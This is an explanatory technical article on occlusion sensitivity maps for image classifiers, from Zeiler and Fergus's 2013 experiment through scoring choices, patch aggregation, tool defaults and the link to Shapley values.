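# Occlusion sensitivity maps for image classifiers and the choice of occluding patch

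## What occlusion maps are for and where they came from

An occlusion sensitivity map, or occlusion map, is a heatmap of a picture that marks the parts an image classifier's answer depends on. To make one, a researcher covers a small region of the picture, usually a square, called the occluding patch. The researcher then runs the classifier on the altered copy, records how far the score for a chosen class drops, and repeats the process across the picture. The hot spots on the map are the places where the score dropped a lot. The idea dates from 2013 and is still in use. MathWorks' *Understand Network Predictions Using Occlusion* documents a ready-made MATLAB function for it and suggests using it to work out why a network mislabels a picture.

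### Pixels in, scores out

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in a picture and outputs one number for each label on a fixed list. Each pixel in the picture is represented by three numbers, for red, green and blue, usually from 0 to 255, and three zeros make black. In an example from Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, a picture of 32 by 32 pixels supplies 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and the classifier outputs 10 scores. Research typically uses pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, which supply 150,528 numbers, and 1,000 labels, because the standard ImageNet collection of labelled photographs has 1,000 classes.

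The number for one label on one picture is the class score. It comes in two forms, and the difference matters for occlusion. What the network computes first is a raw score, the logit. Lecture slides from Western Washington University point out that raw scores can be negative and don't sum to one, so they can't be probabilities. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating every logit and dividing by the total:

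pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is the logit of class i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all the classes.

A class's probability can change even when its own logit doesn't. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a network gives a photograph a logit of 5 for "Pomeranian", 3 for "tennis ball" and 1 for "keeshond", ignoring the other 997 labels. The exponentials are about 148, 20 and 2.7, so "Pomeranian" gets a probability of 148/171, or 0.87. If the logit of "tennis ball" rises to 5 and the others stay the same, the probability of "Pomeranian" falls to 0.50. When Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) synthesised pictures to push one class as high as possible, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, they used logits because a probability can also go up when the scores of the other classes go down.

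A large drop in a logit can also leave the probability almost unchanged. If the logit for "Pomeranian" drops from 15 to 10 while the other two stay at 3 and 1, the probability only goes from 0.99999 to 0.999. A heatmap of logits would show a big drop there, and a heatmap of probabilities from the same runs of the classifier would show almost none.

Software rescales a photograph's pixel values before they reach the network. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, PyTorch's *resnet50* documentation page says that the software brings the values into the range from 0 to 1, subtracts the channel means (0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue), and divides by the channel standard deviations (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225). A black pixel therefore enters the network as roughly (−2.1, −2.0, −1.8) and a white one as roughly (2.2, 2.4, 2.6), while three zeros stand for a slightly warm mid-gray. So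 a programmer who sets a patch to zero gets a black square if she does it before the rescaling and a gray one if she does it after. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* says that the right preprocessing can differ between model families and even between two sets of weights for one model.

### Object or surroundings

Image classifiers usually train on whole pictures, each with one label that doesn't indicate where the labeled object is. The network can therefore learn to rely on anything that tends to appear with that object. If most photographs of cows include a meadow, a network could classify cows accurately by detecting meadows.

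In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University designed the gray-square experiment to find out whether their model was locating the object or just using the context around it. Their model was a convolutional network, in which each layer slides small learned filters across the output of the layer before. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responds at each place. They had some reason to wonder about context, because one feature map high up in the network responded to a set of photographs that had little in common except the grass in the background.

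The network had eight layers and closely followed the design that won the ImageNet competition the year before. Zeiler and Fergus trained it on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which took about 12 days on a single graphics card. They subtracted the mean image from every input, so the pixel values ranged from roughly −128 to 128. The network's first guess was wrong on 38.4% of the validation images, which was good for the time. PyTorch now lists ResNet-50 weights with an error of about 19% and a large vision transformer (a newer design that processes a picture as a sequence of small tiles) at about 11%. The comparison is rough because test procedures may differ a little, but the 2013 maps come from a network much less accurate than those available today.

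Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a test photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the top predicted label. They show three photographs but don't report the size of the square or the length of its steps. They also don't discuss the square's colour, though Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues later found that it matters (*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2016).

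The first example is an image of a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covers the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" drops sharply. "Pomeranian" remains the top label for most positions of the square, but when the square hides the face and leaves the ball visible, the top label is "tennis ball", which is a reasonable mistake.

In the 2014 conference version by Zeiler and Fergus, the figure gives the correct label for the photograph of a car as "car wheel". The photograph's probability map is most sensitive to the wheel, more so than to the text on the car, but because the wheel is the labelled object, this doesn't show that the network recognises cars by their wheels. As the square moves, the network also predicts "racer", "cab" and "police van", which is consistent with much of the vehicle remaining visible.

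The last scene includes faces and an Afghan hound, and the correct label is "Afghan hound". The probability of that label falls when the square covers the dog. Many more labels take the lead here at one position or another. They include other dogs (two setters, a terrier and a vizsla), things a person wears ("mortarboard", "academic gown", "fur coat" and "neck brace"), as one might expect if the faces are human, and "ice lolly". *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) singles out the ice lolly confusion for further investigation, and the map alone can't explain it. Something in the uncovered part of the picture may have resembled an ice lolly to the network, or the gray square may have contributed.

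### How far three photographs go

Zeiler and Fergus wrote that the examples "clearly show the model is localizing the objects within the scene". That seems fair for these three photographs, but Zeiler and Fergus chose them and the paper doesn't say how, so we can't tell from them how often the claim holds. One could measure this by taking a large random sample of photographs, outlining the object in each, and comparing the average drop inside the outlines with the average drop outside.

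Showing that a network uses the object also doesn't show that it ignores the surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus claim only that the network is *not just* using broad scene context. Their evidence supports only this weaker claim, because a small square can hide a dog's face but not a whole meadow.

Later researchers swapped entire backgrounds to measure how much a classifier depends on the background matching the object. *Noise or Signal* (2020) compares accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with accuracy on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, and calls the difference the BG-Gap. The paper also reports that models can make accurate predictions from backgrounds alone.

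Current networks do the same to a degree. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 of them in *How Far Is Too Far?*. When they cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and placed them on plain black, plain white or noise backgrounds, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points. They also removed the object and had a generative model fill the hole. Six representative networks still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Traces of the object's shape left by the repainting might explain some of this, but probably not a hundredfold difference. So, to answer the 2013 question, these networks mostly use the object but get real help from the surroundings.

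How much the background helps depends heavily on the object's class. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted the same cut-out objects onto eight kinds of background and compared each result with the object on flat gray. Averaged over 20 classifiers, accuracy on airplanes fell by 51 percentage points when the background was a building and by 4 when it was clouds. Li then searched for the assignment of backgrounds to objects that gave the lowest overall accuracy, with no background used twice, and tested it on new photographs. Across 14 classifiers not used in the search, mean accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 50.3% for random assignments.

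In Li's tests, no background changed the accuracy for dogs by more than about two points. Two of the three photographs in Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 figure have a dog as the correct answer, so they may come from the part of ImageNet where context matters least. The comparison isn't exact, because Li counted any breed as correct and Zeiler and Fergus needed the right one, but it is a good reason not to generalise from their figure to airplanes.

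### Checking the inside of the network

Zeiler and Fergus also used the gray square for a second purpose, arguably closer to the main subject of their paper. They had developed a method for visualizing what a feature map responds to. It takes one strong activation, sets all the others in that layer to zero, and runs the network's operations approximately in reverse, layer by layer, to produce a pattern of pixels. The resulting pictures show recognizable things such as dog faces, lettering, and wheels, but a method like this could produce convincing pictures that have little to do with what drives the feature map.

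Occlusion gives an independent check on the drawings. For each of the three photographs, Zeiler and Fergus picked the feature map in the fifth layer, the top convolutional one, that responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. They summed its activity over all locations and recorded the total for each position of the square. If the drawing is right, the total should fall when the square covers the part of the photograph that appears in the drawing, and it did fall strongly. They took this as validation of their other drawings too, though three of the layer's 256 maps is again a small sample.

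The check also showed that the strongest feature map and the class probability can depend on different parts of the image. For the Pomeranian, both depended on the dog's face. For the car, the strongest map responded to the text, while the probability depended most on the wheel. In the scene with the hound, the strongest map responded to the faces, while the probability depended on the dog. The authors attribute this to the classifier's use of many feature maps at once. Looking only at the strongest map would have given the wrong explanation for two of the three classifications.

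They also used covering to test whether the network represents a part of the face, such as an eye, consistently across pictures. They took five dogs photographed from the front, covered the same part of the face in each, and recorded which features in a layer went up and which went down. If hiding the left eye changes the features in a similar way in every picture, the network has some internal notion of that part. Their measure counts disagreements in direction between pairs of pictures, so a lower score means more consistency. In the fifth layer it was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for randomly placed covers. In the seventh layer the scores were much closer (0.068 or 0.069 against 0.073), and they guess that this is because the upper layers do more to distinguish breeds. Five dogs is a small sample, and the error margins in the seventh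 layer are larger than the differences.

### Small changes and large ones

The main alternative appeared within a month of the gray square. Simonyan and colleagues computed the derivative of a class's logit with respect to every pixel, which gives the rate at which the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly, and drew the size of that derivative as a map. Such a gradient map describes how the score responds to tiny changes in the original picture, and *SmoothGrad* (2017) notes that raw gradient maps tend to look noisy. Occlusion makes a large change, such as covering a dog's face with a gray square, and records the score the network actually produces for the altered picture. The two kinds of map can therefore disagree without either being wrong. Computing a gradient requires access to the network's internals, because it means working backwards through the layers. An occlusion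 map of class scores requires only inputs and outputs, so it can be made even for a classifier behind a web service, as long as the service returns the score (the feature-map check does require internal access). Grün and colleagues class gradient methods as white-box and occlusion as black-box. Occlusion takes more computing time, because it requires a fresh run for every position of the patch, while a gradient map takes a single backward pass. *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) describes the exhaustive version of occlusion, which covers every pixel location in turn, as typically infeasible for larger images.

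## How the sliding patch produces a map

Two people can apply the method to the same photograph and network and get maps that look quite different if they subtract different scores or combine overlapping patches differently.

### From a picture to a list of drops

Let x be the picture, as a grid of pixel values. The mask m is a grid of the same size, with a 1 at every pixel under the patch and a 0 everywhere else. The fill f holds the values to paint into the patch. The masked picture is then

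x′ = x(1 − m) + f·m

where the multiplication works pixel by pixel. Outside the patch m is 0, so the formula returns the original pixel, and inside it m is 1, so the formula returns the fill. If the fill is a mid-gray of 128, a pixel with the value 200 stays at 200 outside the patch and becomes 128 inside it. Captum, a PyTorch library of attribution methods (methods that assign each part of an input a share of the model's output), builds its masked pictures with this expression. The fill can be a single number or a whole second picture, such as a blurred copy of the first. In the second case, each pixel under the patch takes its value from the same place in the second picture.

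The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on x, choose a class, and note its score s(x).
2. Place the patch in the top-left corner and build x′.
3. Run the classifier on x′ and note the score s(x′) of the same class.
4. Record the drop, s(x) − s(x′).
5. Move the patch to the right by a fixed number of pixels, the stride. At the end of a row, go back to the left edge and down by the stride. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the patch has passed over the whole picture.

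Each patch goes onto a fresh copy of x, so only one region is hidden at a time. The chosen class stays the same throughout, even if another class scores higher at some positions. It is usually the correct label or the network's top prediction, but any class will do, and someone investigating a mistake may want maps for both the wrong label and the correct one. The second map needs no extra runs, because every run outputs scores for all the classes. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, returns a map for every class at once. PyTorch's *Model Interpretability using Captum*, a tutorial, runs the procedure twice on a photograph of a dog and a cat, once for "Labrador" and once for "Persian cat", although the first set of runs already produced the cat's scores.

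A positive drop means the class scored higher with the original content than with the fill. In an example from MathWorks' reference page for the MATLAB function *occlusionSensitivity*, the network labels a photograph "golden retriever", and the dog's left eye and ear strongly influence the score for that label.

A drop of zero means that covering the region did not change the classifier's score. The classifier may not use that region, or the rest of the image may contain enough evidence without it, as when the patch hides one of two dogs. The drop is also zero when the fill matches what it covers.

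A negative drop means the score rose when the patch covered a region. The PyTorch tutorial calls such regions distractors. Hiding the cat, for example, might raise the score for "Labrador". The patch itself may also have added something that resembles the class, so a negative drop doesn't prove that the hidden content was lowering the score.

### From drops to pixels

Each patch position now has one number, but a heatmap needs a number for each pixel. In an invented example, the picture is 5 by 5 pixels, the patch is 3 by 3, and the stride is 1. The patch fits in three positions across and three down, which makes nine runs. The uncovered picture scores 0.90.

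| Patch position | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | score 0.88, drop 0.02 | score 0.85, drop 0.05 | score 0.87, drop 0.03 |
| Middle | score 0.80, drop 0.10 | score 0.30, drop 0.60 | score 0.75, drop 0.15 |
| Bottom | score 0.86, drop 0.04 | score 0.82, drop 0.08 | score 0.88, drop 0.02 |

The simplest map puts each drop at the centre of its patch. That gives a 3 by 3 grid with 0.60 in the middle, and the outermost ring of pixels has no value because a full patch can't be centred there. A MATLAB option lets the patch hang over the edge, so that the first one is centred on the corner of the picture. Only about a quarter of that patch lies on the picture, so it hides less and will probably produce a smaller drop. Centring can also limit the choice of patch width and stride. An earlier version of MONAI ran only if both were odd or both were even.

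With a larger stride, the grid of drops is much smaller than the picture, and software stretches it to fit. MATLAB can do this in blocks or with smooth interpolation. The smooth version looks more detailed, but it contains no more information than the blocks.

The second approach gives each pixel the average drop of all the patches that covered it. Captum does this by adding up the drops at each pixel and then, as the Captum code for this step shows, dividing by the number of patches that contributed. In the example, all nine patches cover the central pixel. Their drops add up to 1.09, so the central pixel gets 1.09/9, or 0.12. The complete averaged map looks like this:

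| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Row 2 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Row 3 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Row 4 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Row 5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The central pixel is now cooler than all eight of its neighbours, even though the patch with the drop of 0.60 was centred on it. That drop counts towards all nine pixels in the inner block, but the central pixel averages it with eight small drops, while the pixel in row 4, column 4 averages it with only three.

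The low value makes some sense, because eight other patches also hid the central pixel and none lowered the score by more than 0.15. Hiding that pixel alone probably has little effect. The score seems to fall sharply only when the patch hides the whole inner block at once. Neither map shows this directly, though the grid of nine drops comes closer.

The dip in the middle appears partly because the picture is so small. In a full-size photograph, pixels away from the edges all lie under about the same number of patches, so averaging acts as a blur roughly as wide as the patch and turns an isolated large drop into a plateau. Averaging lowers the peak in either case. In the small picture, no pixel in the averaged map exceeds 0.21, although one patch lowered the score by 0.60, so a pixel's value in an averaged map isn't the drop that covering that spot would produce. Drops and rises can also cancel,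 so a pixel under one patch that lowers the score by 0.2 and another that raises it by 0.2 gets a zero.

A third approach adds up the drops without dividing. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) define the occlusion map this way in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*. The central pixel in the example then gets 1.09, which is more than the score could drop.

The bigger problem with plain sums is that they inflate values near the centre. Suppose each of the nine patches lowers the score by 0.10, so that no place matters more than any other. The averaged map is correctly flat at 0.10, but the summed map has 0.90 in the centre and 0.10 in the corners, because nine patches cover the central pixel and only one covers each corner. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with a patch of 29 by 29 and a stride of 3, a pixel well inside the picture lies under 81 to 100 patches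 and a corner pixel lies under one. The summed map therefore fades towards the edges over a band about as wide as the patch. This can look reasonable because people tend to put the subject in the middle of a photograph.

Qiu and colleagues measured a related effect in RISE, a method that covers pictures with random patterns instead of a sliding square. The patterns cover some places more often than others, so when the probability hardly depends on what they hide, for instance because the object fills the frame, the RISE map looks nearly the same for every picture. Qiu and colleagues counted a map as degraded in this way if its correlation with the average pattern exceeded 0.8, which happened in about 7.4% of cases. This figure doesn't apply to the sliding square, because RISE adds up scores, so its coverage pattern appears even when hiding things has no effect. The sliding-square map adds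 up drops in the score, which are zero in that case, so its coverage pattern appears only if covering almost anything lowers the score a little.

Dividing a summed map by its total doesn't stop it from favouring the centre, because every pixel is divided by the same number. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, add each patch's value to every pixel it covers and then rescale the map this way. Their value measures how far the network's internal features move, not how far a class score falls. The division also removes the original scale, so an image that the patches barely affected can get a map as bright as that of an image they affected strongly.

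### Which score to subtract

The formula works with logits or with probabilities, and a large drop in a logit can leave the probability almost unchanged, as the earlier Pomeranian example showed. With only two classes, one can see exactly when this happens. If d is the margin, meaning the logit of the chosen class minus the logit of the other, softmax reduces to

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A margin of 8 gives a probability of 0.9997, a margin of 4 gives 0.9820, and a margin of 0 gives 0.5. A patch that reduces the margin from 8 to 4 lowers the probability by only about 0.018, while an equal reduction from 4 to 0 lowers it by 0.482. When a network is very confident, its probability map therefore shows mainly the patches that remove most of the margin.

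Logits don't flatten out like this, but a logit map can show a drop where the probabilities haven't changed. If a gray square lowers every logit by 2, the map of any one logit shows a drop of 2 there, but the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the differences between logits. A logit map also misses any patch that raises only another class's logit, even if the predicted class changes.

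Xplique, another library of attribution methods, recommends logits, on the grounds that explaining a logit explains the class itself, while explaining the softmax output explains why that class is more likely than the others. Its newer documentation repeats the advice for classification in general. The distinction is fair, but it is also a reason to use softmax when the question is why a network chose "Pomeranian" *over* "keeshond", because a single logit leaves out the comparison.

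One compromise is to subtract margins, where the margin d is the logit of the chosen class minus the highest logit among the other classes. The margin is unaffected by changes that shift all logits equally, falls when the highest competing logit rises, and doesn't flatten out when the classifier is nearly certain. The class with the highest competing logit can change from one patch position to the next, so when comparing two particular classes, it is cleaner to fix the competing class in advance.

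Relative drops divide by the original score:

(s(x) − s(x′)) / s(x)

In the small example, the central patch has a relative drop of 0.60/0.90, or 67%. Using relative drops doesn't change the pattern within one picture, because every drop is divided by the same original probability, but it does affect comparisons between pictures. A fall from 0.90 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.10 to 0.05 are both relative drops of 50%, while the absolute drops are 0.45 and 0.05. Whether they should count as equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. When the original probability is tiny, small fluctuations produce very large percentages.

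Relative drops make little sense for logits because zero has no special meaning on the logit scale. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities the same but changes the percentages. If the original logit is negative, dividing by it also reverses the sign of the drop.

A programmer who saves all the logits from each run can compute probabilities, margins and relative drops afterwards, so there is no need to choose among these measures before the runs. If a region stands out in the logit map but not in the probability map, the two maps together are more informative than either alone.

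### Counting the runs

Along one side of the picture, the number of patch positions is

(N − k)/t + 1

where N is the side of the picture, k the side of the patch and t the stride. If the division leaves a remainder, Captum rounds up and cuts off the part of the last patch that sticks out. A 29 by 29 patch with a stride of 3 on a 224 by 224 picture gives (224 − 29)/3 + 1 = 66 positions along each side, so the map needs 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs, plus one for the uncovered picture. With a stride of 1 the number is 196 × 196 = 38,416. Halving the stride roughly quadruples the work.

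Published mask counts don't always match the formula. Qiu and colleagues report 2,025 masks for pictures of 224 by 224, with a patch of 50 by 50 and a stride of 3, but the formula gives 59 × 59 = 3,481. A stride of 4 would give 2,025 if the number of steps is rounded up, as in Captum, so the stated stride may be a slip, or their program may have placed the patches differently.

At an assumed speed of 1,000 pictures a second, the 4,356 runs for one photograph take a little over four seconds, and mapping 50,000 photographs, the size of ImageNet's validation set, would take about two and a half days. Three-dimensional medical scans need many more runs because the patch is a cube that also has to slide in a third direction. For a scan of 224 points a side, a 29-point cube with the same stride needs 66³ = 287,496 runs. MONAI lets the user restrict the map to a box around the region of interest,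 which can save many runs if the user knows where to look.

The first remedy for slow maps is batching. The masked pictures don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can process many at the same time. In batches of 128, the 4,356 runs become 35 calls to the network. The number of calculations stays the same and the map is identical apart from rounding, but the card spends less time idle. Larger batches use more memory. The MathWorks function processes 128 pictures per batch by default, while Captum processes one masked picture at a time unless the user asks for more. Someone who finds Captum too slow may only need to change that setting.

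A coarser grid requires fewer runs. The PyTorch tutorial uses a 45 by 45 patch with a stride of 9, which takes 21 × 21 = 441 runs, about a tenth of the 4,356. According to a comment in its code, a smaller stride gives finer detail but takes longer. One can also start with a coarse grid and rescan the most sensitive area with a smaller stride, although the first pass may miss a small feature.

Instead of a fixed grid, *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* uses the results so far to decide where the next patch goes and how large it is. The search works in a loop:

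1. Cover a randomly chosen place and record the drop in probability.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the drops collected so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the drop for every position and patch size not yet tried, with an uncertainty for each prediction.
3. Choose the next position and size by expected improvement, a rule that balances places with a large predicted drop against places where the prediction is very uncertain.
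4. Cover that place, add the result to the data, and return to step 2.

After 200 runs, the model's predictions for the whole picture become the map. The paper compares this with an exhaustive search, which takes 401,408 runs because it tries eight patch sizes, from 50 to 150 pixels, at each of the 50,176 pixels. In tests on 500 ImageNet pictures with VGG16, a network from 2014, the 200-run maps also had a larger share of their total inside a box drawn around the object than the exhaustive maps did.

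In practice, the search saves fewer runs than the difference between those two numbers, because hardly anyone runs the exhaustive version. Using 200 runs cuts the count by a factor of about 22 compared with 4,356, but only about 2 compared with the tutorial's 441. Fitting the Gaussian process also takes time that grows with the cube of the number of runs, and the paper compares counts and growth rates without reporting measured times. The search is most useful when each call to the classifier is slow or costs money, as with a commercial web service. Because it looks for the largest drops, it may sample weaker regions thinly, leaving the map there largely the statistical model's guess.

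Valois and colleagues reduce the number of runs differently. They compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to the picture, place more patches where the gradient is large, and discard patches that overlap too much. This requires access to the network's internals, so it loses one of the main attractions of occlusion. If the patches' effects are simply summed, regions with large gradients also look brighter because more patches land there, though discarding overlapping patches should limit this.

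### Defaults in current software

Four widely available tools have different default settings. The defaults below for MATLAB, MONAI and Captum come from their documentation and code as of 2026. Those for Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity* come from an older edition of its manual.

| Software | Default fill | Default patch and stride | Score | Important regions are | Overlapping patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
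| MATLAB, by MathWorks | Mean of each colour channel | 20% and 10% of the picture's size | Softmax probability, for classification | High | One value per position, with optional enlargement |
| MONAI | Fades to 0 towards the centre of the patch | 16 pixels, overlapping by a quarter | Probability | Low | Weighted average |
| Xplique | 0 | 3 and 3 pixels | Model output, preferably logits | High | No overlap at the default stride |
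| Captum | 0 | User sets the patch, stride 1 | Model output | High | Average |

Default patch sizes differ widely between tools. On a 224 by 224 picture, MATLAB covers squares of 45 by 45 pixels in steps of 22, which takes 81 runs of the classifier if every square has to fit inside the picture. Xplique's default is a 3 by 3 square, which hides very little of a photograph and needs about 5,500 runs. With their default settings, the two tools will probably produce maps with little in common, mostly because of those settings.

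The zeros in the table mean black or gray, depending on the rescaling described earlier. In the PyTorch tutorial, Captum receives a rescaled picture, so zero is gray. MATLAB's default is the picture's average red, green and blue, which is usually a muted color.

MONAI's default patch has a soft edge. The mask m in the formula falls smoothly from 1 at the centre of the patch to 0 at the border, so the original content fades out towards the middle. Where patches overlap, MONAI gives more weight to those centred closer to a pixel, because they hid it more thoroughly.

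The sign in MONAI needs care because it has changed. In MONAI (2020), the function subtracted the score under the patch from the original score, so high values marked the important regions, as in the other three tools. The next version and the current one return the score under the patch with no subtraction, so important regions have low values. A colour scale chosen for the old function would highlight the least important regions if applied to the new function's output.

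The current default returns probabilities, which are never negative, so lower values mark more important regions. Subtracting the map from the original probability gives the drop in probability for each region. The explanatory text in both later versions adds to the confusion by describing more negative values as a sign of a more important region, which would be right for a map of changes, where the original score is subtracted from the new one.

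MONAI converts logits into probabilities with softmax if the input image has more than one channel and with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), if it has only one, however many classes there are. X-rays and CT scans usually have one channel. With three classes, the sigmoid is applied to each logit separately, so the three results needn't sum to one, and a gain for one class no longer lowers the others. If the network was trained with softmax, the map therefore shows numbers that aren't its actual probabilities. The user can avoid this by explicitly passing softmax to MONAI as the activation function.

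## How patch size, shape and step change the map

Maps made with very small and very large patches differ in what they measure as well as in sharpness. Each drop in the classifier's score measures the joint effect of hiding everything under the patch while the rest of the picture stays intact. If a patch over a dog's face hides the eyes, the nose and some grass, the resulting drop usually isn't the sum of the drops from hiding each one separately.

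### Spare cues and joint cues

Suppose two classifiers each use only two cues, a and b, which equal 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. The first classifier's score is max(a, b), so either cue is enough, as when one ear is enough to recognise a dog. The second's score is min(a, b), so it needs both cues, as it might need two wheels to recognise a bicycle. Both classifiers give a score of 1 when both cues are visible.

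| | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when the patch hides a | 0 | 1 |
| Drop when the patch hides b | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of these two drops | 0 | 2 |
| Drop when the patch hides both | 1 | 1 |

If the classifier's score is the maximum of two equally strong cues, hiding either cue alone doesn't change the score, so a map made with small patches is blank even though the two cues produce the entire score. If the score is the minimum of the two, hiding either cue removes the entire score, so the two drops add up to twice the score. A patch that covers both cues gives the correct total drop in both cases, but it can't show that there are two cues.

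The gap between the joint drop and the sum of the separate drops is the interaction between the cues. It is +1 for max and −1 for min. One can see where it goes by writing the models as polynomials. For cues that are 0 or 1, min(a, b) is the same as ab, and max(a, b) is the same as a + b − ab. Let u and v be the changes in a and b, so that each is −1 if the patch hides the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Starting from the full picture, the scores are

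min: 1 + u + v + uv

max: 1 − uv

If the patch hides only one cue, either u or v is zero, so the term uv, the only term in the max model, is also zero.

In *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), Deng, Zou and colleagues prove a general version by expanding the network's output as a Taylor series, a sum of products of the pixel changes. The drop from hiding one pixel contains only terms in that pixel's own change. The drop from hiding a patch also contains the interactions among the pixels under it, but not their interactions with pixels outside it. Every pixel under the patch gets the same value. The expansion doesn't strictly apply to the many networks with ReLU units, because a ReLU's output has a kink at zero. For these, Deng and colleagues suggest reasoning from networks that use a smooth approximation to the ReLU.

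The drop in score from hiding a region depends on what else is in the picture. If one wheel of the bicycle is outside the frame, the min model already scores 0, and hiding the other wheel changes nothing. So a map shows a region's effect in one particular picture.

Covering two places at once can reveal redundant cues that lie far apart. The number of pairs to try grows from 3,240 with 81 patch positions, which is feasible for a few pictures, to about 9.5 million with 4,356 positions.

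### One pixel at a time

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) shows maps of one picture made with gray squares of several sizes. Only the bigger squares produce a map that concentrates on the main subject. The max model would predict this, because the pixels next to a very small patch usually carry much the same information as those under it.

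One experiment used the smallest possible patch, setting one pixel at a time to zero, and compared the resulting map with one from Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the picture and multiplies it by the change in each pixel. For a handwritten zero, the researchers removed pixels in the order each map ranked them and measured the class score. The top pixels from the occlusion map lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. Integrated Gradients had marked the empty middle of the digit. Perhaps no single pixel there matters much, but filling in many of them would make the digit look less like a zero.

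This led them to a test called Sensitivity-n. A map passes it for a given n if, for every set of n pixels, the values of those pixels add up to the drop from hiding them all together:

Σ Rᵢ = s(x) − s(x with the set hidden)

Here Rᵢ is the map's value for pixel i, and the sum runs over the pixels in the set. Single-pixel occlusion passes for n = 1 by construction. In the max model, it assigns zero to both cues and fails for n = 2, because hiding both lowers the score by one point. A map that assigns one half to each cue passes for n = 2 but fails for n = 1.

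No choice of values would pass both tests. The case n = 1 fixes each pixel's value as the drop from hiding that pixel alone. For larger sets to pass too, every joint drop must equal the sum of the single drops, so a pixel must contribute the same amount whichever other pixels are hidden. The score is then a sum with one term per pixel. Ancona and colleagues call such a model linear, although the terms themselves can be nonlinear, as in a² + b², where occlusion also passes. For any other model, one number per pixel cannot give the correct drop for every set of pixels.

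The proof's claim that the failure occurs in a pair of pixels isn't quite right for a single picture. With max(a, b, c) and all three cues visible, every single cue and every pair passes the test, and only the full set of three fails. The conclusion still holds because some set fails.

No method can fully pass this test on an ordinary network, so they measured how close each one comes. For each input and each n, from one up to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random sets of n features. They then computed the correlation between the summed values of each set and the actual drop in the output when those features were hidden, and averaged the results over about a thousand inputs per dataset. The image networks ranged from small ones for handwritten digits to Inception V3, a network from 2015. They also tested two text classifiers, hiding words instead of pixels.

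The correlation for single-feature occlusion fell steadily as n grew in all their experiments, although it stayed fairly high for medium-sized sets on the simple models. On one text network, which was so shallow that it behaved almost linearly, all the methods agreed and did well at nearly every n. They concluded that occlusion is better for identifying the few most important features, while Integrated Gradients is better for capturing effects that many features produce together.

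This is indirect evidence about a sliding square, because the random sets are scattered over the picture, whereas a patch hides everything in one place. The falling correlation shows that single-pixel drops aren't additive, but it doesn't show how close to additive the drops from 29-pixel squares would be.

### Averaging over what else is hidden

The usual way to divide a joint effect fairly comes from game theory. Imagine that the whole picture is covered and one uncovers its parts one by one, in random order. The Shapley value of a part is the average rise in the score at the moment that part appears. For d parts it is

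φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the score when only the parts in S are visible. The Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score of the full picture and the score of the fully covered one.

Occlusion uses only one of these sets, the one that contains all the other parts. This set has a weight of 1/d in the Shapley average. If we cut a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 49 tiles of 32 by 32, occlusion needs 49 masked runs, and the exact Shapley values need 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion. In practice, we estimate the Shapley values by sampling random orders of the tiles. A hundred orders take roughly 4,800 runs, which is close to the number a fine sliding map needs. The parts also have to be separate tiles, because we can't uncover overlapping patches independently.

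In the two-cue models, each cue has a Shapley value of 1/2. With max, the first cue to appear adds 1 to the score and the second adds 0. With min, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Deng and colleagues show that the Shapley value divides every interaction equally among the features involved. The cues therefore get the same values in both models, although occluding either cue alone lowers the score by 0 with max and by 1 with min.

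*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate from a single set. It states that the estimate is unbiased when the features outside the patch are independent of those inside it, and biased otherwise. An example in the same paper shows that this condition can't be right.

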